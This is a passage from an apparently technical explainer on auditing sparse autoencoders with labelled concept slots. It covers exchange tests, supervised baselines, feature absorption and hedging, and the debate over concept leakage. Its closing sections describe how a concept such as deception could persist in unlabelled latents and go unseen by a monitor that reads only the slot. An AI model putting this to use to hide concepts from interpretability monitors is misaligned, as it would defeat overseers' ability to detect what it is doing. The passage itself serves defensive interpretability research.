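Removal shows whether the model can do without the slots. An exchange sets the two groups against each other by decoding the slots from one input with the free latents from another. Take the slots from "What is Alice's birth date?" and the free latents from "What is Bob's university?", and insert the result while GPT-2 processes the question about Bob. Several answers are informative:

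- Bob's birth date suggests that the slots determine the relation and leave the person alone.
- Bob's university means that the slots have failed to change the relation.
- Alice's birth date suggests that the slots also carry information about the person.

In Yang and colleagues' swap test, a large enough multiple of a slot's decoder direction can outweigh copies of the old concept without removing them. In an exchange, the slots keep their natural values, so they are less able to outweigh those copies.

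The auditor should also insert the complete activation from "What is Bob's birth date?" as a comparison, because GPT-2 can still read "university" in the question. If that does not change the answer, the information that matters is elsewhere in the model. Exchanging slots between two questions about the same relation should not change the answer, so any errors there measure the damage from combining the parts.

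RAVEL, another part of SAEBench, is a similar test for ordinary SAEs. It moves selected latent values from one entity to another, for example to make a language model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The score averages how well this changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others. RAVEL first uses 7,000 examples to learn which latents to move, a step that slots make unnecessary.

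A successful exchange does not mean that the free latents are empty. The model may follow the slots because their signal is stronger, or because it ignores the copy. The slots may also replace too much. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe an extreme case in which every combination of attributes has its own latent. Changing one latent then replaces the whole activation and looks like perfect control. To detect this, they measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If v is a latent's contribution and r is the reconstruction without the bias, the latent's share is

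(v · r) / ‖r‖²

For two latents that contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the shares are 9/25 (36%) and 16/25 (64%). Editing one attribute should not require removing nearly everything.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

If an exchange fails, the SAE may be at fault, or it may be impossible to control the concept at that point in the model. Makelov and colleagues provide a way to tell. They use labels to calculate one vector for each value of an attribute, without training an SAE. Their task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". The vector for Mary as the recipient is

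u_Mary = (average activation when Mary is the recipient) − (overall average activation)

Vectors for the repeated name and for the order of the names are calculated in the same way. The edit to change the recipient from Mary to John subtracts u_Mary and adds u_John. It succeeds if the model's next word matches the one it produces with the real activation from a sentence in which John is the recipient.

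This made it possible to compare SAEs with what labels alone can achieve. Basic SAEs trained on the task's own activations reconstructed them well enough for the model to do the task, but gave much less control than the supervised vectors. Good reconstruction was therefore not enough for good control. TopK and gated SAEs, both recent designs, came close to the supervised vectors. Control was much worse when the decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values, so learning them helped. The main limitation is that researchers have to choose the right attributes, which is easier for such formulaic sentences than for ordinary text.

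The same averages can locate a leak. The activation is the sum of the slot part, free part, bias and error. The bias is constant and cancels, so a concept's vector u is the sum of the vectors calculated from the slots, the free latents and the error. Suppose u is (2, 0), with (1.2, 0.3) from the slots, (0.7, −0.3) from the free latents and (0.1, 0) from the error. The formula for shares, with u in place of r, gives 60% for the slots, 35% for the free latents and 5% for the error. These shares are easier to interpret than a total of squared covariances, but they measure only linear information. Makelov and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the vector for an attribute that is not linearly detectable shrinks to zero.

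### What else a slot reveals

The tests so far mostly concern leakage into free latents. To test for leakage into slots, the auditor keeps the concept fixed and trains a probe to predict something else from the slot's activation. For example, all birth-city questions have the same label. If the birth-city slot's activation predicts the city, the person or the wording of the question better than it does after shuffling, the slot carries more information than its label. The probe should be nonlinear, because one number can encode several answers in an arbitrary order.

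The definition of leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga gives for concept-based models offers a related measure. If S is a slot's activation, C its true label and A another concept or the task's answer, there is leakage when

I(S; A) > I(C; A)

where I is mutual information. This criterion can miss leakage in an inaccurate slot, because errors about C lower the left side and may hide extra information about A. Measuring the information separately among inputs with the concept and inputs without it avoids this problem. If the slot identifies C perfectly, the two methods give the same amount.

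These measures suit slots better than free latents. A slot is a single number, so an auditor can divide its range into intervals and count how often each answer occurs in each one. Thousands of free latents have too many combinations to count, so the probe's minimum is the practical alternative. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that mutual information can be estimated but not computed exactly when representations are continuous and have many dimensions.

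Whether a positive result indicates a problem depends on what information is shared. Finding the city in AlignSAE's birth-city slot would only mean that the value loss had worked, but the presence of the person's employer would be harder to justify. The slot's activation may also vary with how clearly a question expresses the relation, which is arguably part of the concept.

### An audit plan

An auditor should compare the divided SAE with two others of the same size, one trained without the penalty and one without labels, and repeat the training with at least three random seeds. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs with three seeds each, the top-scoring SAE on several benchmarks changed with every seed. The auditor should also set aside test inputs and decide what counts as a meaningful difference before seeing any results.

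| Test | Evidence for separation | Evidence against separation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between labels and free latents | Total and largest value within the shuffled range | Either value clearly above it |
| Linear and nonlinear probes on the free latents | Near chance, although the same probes find planted leaks | Close to the ordinary SAE's score |
| Decoding without the slots | New probes near chance, and the model loses the concept but little else | New probes recover the concept from the free part |
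| Exchange | The model follows the slots about as often as it follows a complete replacement, and other attributes stay the same | It follows the free latents although a complete replacement works |
| Prediction from a slot with its concept fixed | No better than with shuffled data, apart from information the slot is meant to carry | The slot predicts unrelated attributes |

Mixed results are likely, and the most important case is when the exchange succeeds but a probe on the free latents succeeds too. The slots would then control the model's answer, but the free latents would still contain information about the concept. That information could be a second copy of the concept or a related property, such as scales for the concept of reptiles. To check which it is, the auditor can repeat the probe on inputs that have only one of the two, such as reptiles without visible scales and fish with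 scales. If the probe still identifies the reptiles, scales cannot explain its success.

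## Why shared information comes back, and whether it does harm

The terms of a divided SAE's loss can conflict. The cross-covariance penalty falls when slots and free latents vary separately, while the reconstruction error often falls when both carry some information about the same concept. The form of the slots, correlations in the data, and the value and sparsity terms all contribute to this conflict. Researchers disagree about how much the resulting leakage matters. That seems to depend on whether someone uses a slot to change the model's behaviour or to monitor it.

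The arguments below about slot directions, correlated concepts and the value loss are inferences from the loss and the data. Yang and colleagues did not test them.

### One direction per slot

A slot adds one fixed vector to the reconstruction, scaled by one number, so its contribution always lies on the same line. Suppose the activation on a birth-city question is the sum of a vector common to all such questions and a smaller vector that depends on the city. The slot can supply the common vector. But AlignSAE's data has 50 birth cities, and if their vectors point in different directions, the slot can't reproduce them. The reconstruction then loses the city vectors unless the free latents supply them.

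If each city gets a free latent that is active only on birth-city questions about people born there, the 50 latents together reveal the concept perfectly, although none of them copies the slot. They add very little to the penalty. When the six relations are equally common, as are the 50 cities, and every active latent has the value 1, a single free latent active on all birth-city questions would have a covariance of 0.139 with the slot and add 0.0193 to the penalty. The 50 city latents would each have a covariance of 0.0028, and the squares of these covariances add up to 0.0004, a fiftieth as much. A linear probe could recover the concept equally well in both cases, because it can add up the 50 latents.

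The failed swaps that Yang and colleagues report are consistent with this limit. At strength α = 2, about 15% of swaps failed, but the model still gave the right kind of answer in 75.3% of those failures. At α = 10, 77% failed, and 83.0% of those answers were of the right kind. In one failure, the question asked where Jesse Kian Tate went to college, and the swap pushed the model towards "major". The model answered "Geography" instead of the correct major, "Physical Therapy". The swap adds the same vector for every person, so it can push the model towards majors in general, but the particular major has to come from the rest of the activation or from earlier positions in the text.

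### Correlated concepts

Each question in the biographical data involves only one relation, so the labels "employer" and "work city" never occur together, but their answers are correlated. Each of the 327 companies in the data has a headquarters city, and Yang and colleagues count the possible profiles without a separate factor for the work city, so a person's employer apparently determines their work city. A free latent that identifies the employer would then also predict the answer to a work-city question. If the work-city slot's value encodes the city, the slot and the free latent can't be independent unless one of them loses information.

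When concepts can occur together, forcing their latents to be uncorrelated can also change the slot's decoder direction. In the earlier example, where 90% of reptiles and 5% of other animals have scales, a free latent for scales has zero covariance with a perfect reptile slot only if it is one eighteenth as strong on scaly reptiles as on other scaly animals. The reconstruction of a scaly reptile then lacks 94% of the scales vector. The reptile slot is active on all of these images, so training can reduce the error by adding some of the scales vector to the slot's decoder direction. Adding 85% of the vector minimizes the squared error.

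The free latent is now uncorrelated with the slot, but the slot no longer represents only "reptile". Switching the slot on for a picture of a dog would also add most of the usual scales, and the reconstruction would show scales on reptiles that have none. The calculation assumes the penalty reaches zero. AlignSAE gives the penalty a small weight, so less of the scales vector would probably move into the slot.

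### A slot that has to predict the answer

AlignSAE's value loss puts information about the answer into the slots. The reconstruction error puts the same information into the free latents, because the activations for different answers differ in direction as well as size.

The slot's value also scales its vector, which creates a second conflict. Suppose every birth-city question contains two units of the birth-city vector, and the slot has the value 1 for Chicago, 2 for Boston and 3 for Dallas. The slot then supplies one unit too few for Chicago and one too many for Dallas. To correct the reconstruction, one free latent has to add a unit of the birth-city vector for Chicago and another has to subtract a unit for Dallas, so the free latents would carry part of the concept's direction.

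If the three cities are equally common among birth-city questions, the Chicago latent has a covariance of −0.33 with the slot and the Dallas latent has a covariance of 0.33. A Boston latent would have a covariance of zero, but only because the slot gives Boston the middle value. The penalty would therefore discourage some city latents and not others for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The conflict would be milder if the slot encoded the cities as closer values, such as 1.9 and 2.1, that the value head could still distinguish.

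One could test this by training with and without the value loss and comparing the free latents. Yang and colleagues trained a version without that loss, but they report only its binding, its swap success and the language model's answer accuracy.

### Absorption

The sparsity term can also lead a free latent to take over part of a concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

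One demonstration of feature absorption used synthetic activations built from four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When the data was changed so that one feature, the child, occurred only together with another, the parent, the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of both directions. The reconstruction was still perfect, and inputs containing both features needed one active latent instead of two. If both features have strength 1, this lowers the sparsity penalty on those inputs from 2λ to λ, or to 1.41λ if decoder directions must have length 1.

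The same pattern appeared in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. One SAE had a latent for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines how often a latent is right when active with how many of the relevant cases it finds.) This latent was inactive on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly. A latent specific to "short" was active instead. Its similarity to the probe's direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" information.

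Chanin and colleagues then set the "short" latent to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect once they had taken the probe's direction out of the latent's contribution. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the more specific latent.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's estimates are probably too low, because they count only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

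In a divided SAE, labels should prevent part of this, because a loss that compares the slot with its label rises if the slot is inactive when the concept is present. But the loss does not stop a free latent's decoder direction from including the concept. For example, the slot could supply 0.3 units of the concept on some inputs while a more specific free latent supplies the other 0.7. In AlignSAE, the label loss would still be low as long as the correct slot was clearly more active than the other slots.

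Ten thousand free latents beside six slots leave plenty of room for such specific latents. Like the city latents above, each might be active too rarely to add much to the penalty. The appendix version of AlignSAE's loss should reduce the incentive, because its sparsity term covers only the free latents, so weakening a slot does not lower the penalty. Yang and colleagues do not report an absorption rate, so the size of the problem is unknown.

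### Hedging

Absorption moves part of a concept into other latents, while hedging mixes other features into the concept's latent. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates hedging with two correlated features, where the second occurs 20% of the time when the first is present and 10% of the time otherwise. An SAE too narrow to represent both features mixed some of the second into the latent for the first when the sparsity weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.1. Mixing makes the latent active slightly more often, so a strong enough sparsity penalty prevents it. An SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly despite the correlation.

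A strong sparsity penalty would probably not protect a labelled slot in the same way. The labels largely determine when the slot is active, so its decoder direction can include the second feature without the slot activating more often. If no other latent represents the second feature and the decoder has a bias, the direction with the lowest squared error is the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

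A large block of free latents should mostly solve this, since one of them can represent the second feature. But that latent has to correlate with the slot, which the cross-covariance penalty discourages. A strong penalty could bring hedging back even in an SAE with thousands of spare latents, as with the reptile slot that takes on scales. The decoder-only design of El Harzli and colleagues has no free latents, so it is even more vulnerable to hedging.

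### The case against leakage

The debate about whether leakage does harm comes mainly from research on concept bottleneck models. Like the concept-residual models described earlier, these predict labelled concepts and then use them to predict a final answer, such as a bird's species. If a person corrects a wrong concept prediction, which researchers call an intervention, the final answer should improve.

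Critics argue that leakage undermines both explanations and corrections based on concepts. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a concept can't fully explain a component that also carries other information, and changing the component may change that information too. The paper proposes an extra constraint that limits each component to information about its own concept. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues that the value of a leaky component can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues provide some quantitative support in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), where they report that scores for leakage about the final task and about other concepts strongly predict how models behave under interventions.

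These arguments mostly concern leakage into slots. Leakage into free latents adds another problem, because readers may infer from a slot's name that the concept acts only there. If the model also uses a copy of the concept in the free latents, deleting the slot leaves that copy in place, and a monitor that reads only the slot can miss it, with no warning in either case.

### The case for tolerating it

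Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept lists are rarely complete. If X is the input, C the true concepts and Y the correct final answer, the list is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack. A model restricted to the concepts can't use this information, so some leakage is necessary for high accuracy.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with one unit sᵢ for each concept Cᵢ and a shared unlabelled part R, they are:

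- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- **Localization:** I(Y; sᵢ | R, other units) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other concepts)

Sufficiency means that the unlabelled part contains all the information about the answer that the concepts leave out. Localization means that adding a concept's unit to the rest of the code provides as much extra information about the answer as adding the true concept to the other true concepts.

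Localization usually rules out a full copy of a concept in R. If R contained one, sᵢ would add nothing once R was known, so the left side would be zero, but the right side would be zero only if the true concept added nothing to the other concepts. The two sides of the debate therefore largely agree about the kind of duplication that AlignSAE's penalty is meant to prevent. The definition does allow unlabelled information that the concepts lack, such as scales when only "reptile" has a label.

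To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, which is the error in the final answer when every concept unit is set to its true value. With cross-entropy and a sufficiently flexible predictor, the lowest possible value of this loss is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data determine H(Y | C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer when the concepts are known, so minimizing the loss maximizes the useful information in R. Localization is harder to train directly, but the paper suggests it will often follow anyway, because using the corrected unit is simpler for the network than encoding the concept a second time.

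The main experiment classified photographs of 200 bird species using 22 of the 112 available concepts. A leaky model with 500 unlabelled units, trained with L_int, identified the species correctly in 73.3% of photographs, compared with 47.6% for a model whose species predictor learned only from the true concepts. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. The leaky model's accuracy also improved when it received corrected concepts, which did not happen when it was trained without L_int.

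Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two separately trained versions of the non-leaky model. Without L_int, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. This overlap is weaker evidence than the accuracy results because the concept units range from 0 to 1 but the unlabelled ones have no limit, so a small weight on an unlabelled unit can still have a large effect. Small contributions from 500 units can also add up, and they presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

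### When a correct edit makes the answer worse

Interventions may not help even when leakage is benign. Suppose the task is to predict whether a concept is present, and it is present in half the inputs. The concept's unit is wrong on 5% of inputs, equally often whether or not the concept is present, and an unlabelled unit is 1 exactly when the concept's unit is wrong. A predictor that reverses the concept unit's value whenever the unlabelled unit is 1 is always right. Sufficiency and localization both hold exactly. But correcting the concept's unit when it is wrong leaves the unlabelled unit at 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected value, which always turns a right answer into a wrong one.

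*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves more generally that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The harm here is measured as squared error, which has no upper limit, unlike an error rate, which can't exceed 100%.

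L_int would detect the problem in the small example, because it tests the model with every concept corrected. In practice, people correct only a few concepts at a time. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its value before any correction at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for each correction that raised the loss reduced that share to 51.4%.

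With L_int alone, the largest increase in each model averaged only 0.0054, and the extra penalty reduced this to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without either loss. Partial corrections therefore often did harm, but usually not much on average. Harm was greater when the concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

### Steering with a leaky slot

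Espinosa Zarlenga compares localization to the aim of giving each SAE latent a single meaning, and describes steering with such latents as a form of benign leakage. But the successful experiments with L_int trained the final predictor to follow corrected concepts. Researchers usually freeze the language model before fitting an SAE to it, so the SAE can adapt but the model can't learn to follow a slot. A comparable loss would penalize wrong answers from the frozen model after the edited activation is inserted, but none of the four SAE designs compared earlier uses one.

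Some leakage is tolerable when pushing the model towards a concept, as long as the push outweighs any remaining copies of the old concept. The user can also see in the output whether the push worked. AlignSAE's 84.7% success rate for swaps suggests that leakage was not a serious obstacle there. But in the task with two relations per question, swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, although the correct slot was always the most active. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of information from earlier positions in the text, which an edit at one position can't change. If they are right, removing all leakage from the free latents would not have solved the problem.

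Removing a concept is harder, because the edit has to remove every copy that the model uses. If a free latent for "short" has absorbed part of "starts with S", deleting the "starts with S" slot may work on most words but fail on "short". A test on only common examples could easily miss this failure.

### Monitoring with a leaky slot

Yang and colleagues also suggest monitoring slots to see which knowledge a model is using, or whether something is suppressing a safety-relevant slot. Leakage is more dangerous for monitoring than for steering towards a concept, because an inactive slot looks the same whether the concept is absent or active elsewhere.

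The definition of benign leakage offers little protection, because mutual information is an average over all inputs. Suppose a concept is present on half of all inputs and fully determines the outcome. The slot misses 1% of the inputs with the concept, and a free latent is active on exactly those. Given the free latent, the slot still provides about 0.995 bits of information about the outcome, compared with 1 bit for the true concept. Localization therefore holds almost exactly, but a monitor that reads only the slot misses every input on which the free latent is active.

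The missed inputs may also have something in common. The Gemma latent for "starts with S" missed "short" because a more specific latent had taken over that word. A slot for deception could miss one kind of deception that has its own free latent. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using SAE latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour. Changes in the data could make the problem worse. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely reduce the reliability of interventions when the data change, and does not try to refute the safety concerns.

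A monitor can also use a probe that reads the whole code or the original activation and picks up the concept wherever it appears. In the first-letter tests, no SAE's best latents performed as well as the linear probe. Leakage into free latents would not harm this kind of monitor, though the slot would lose much of its value as a simple, labelled indicator.

Leakage into slots could still mislead anyone who relies on a slot's value. In the earlier example, the birth-city slot was 1 for Chicago, 2 for Boston and 3 for Dallas. A monitor that raised an alarm when the slot exceeded 1.5 would miss every question about someone born in Chicago.
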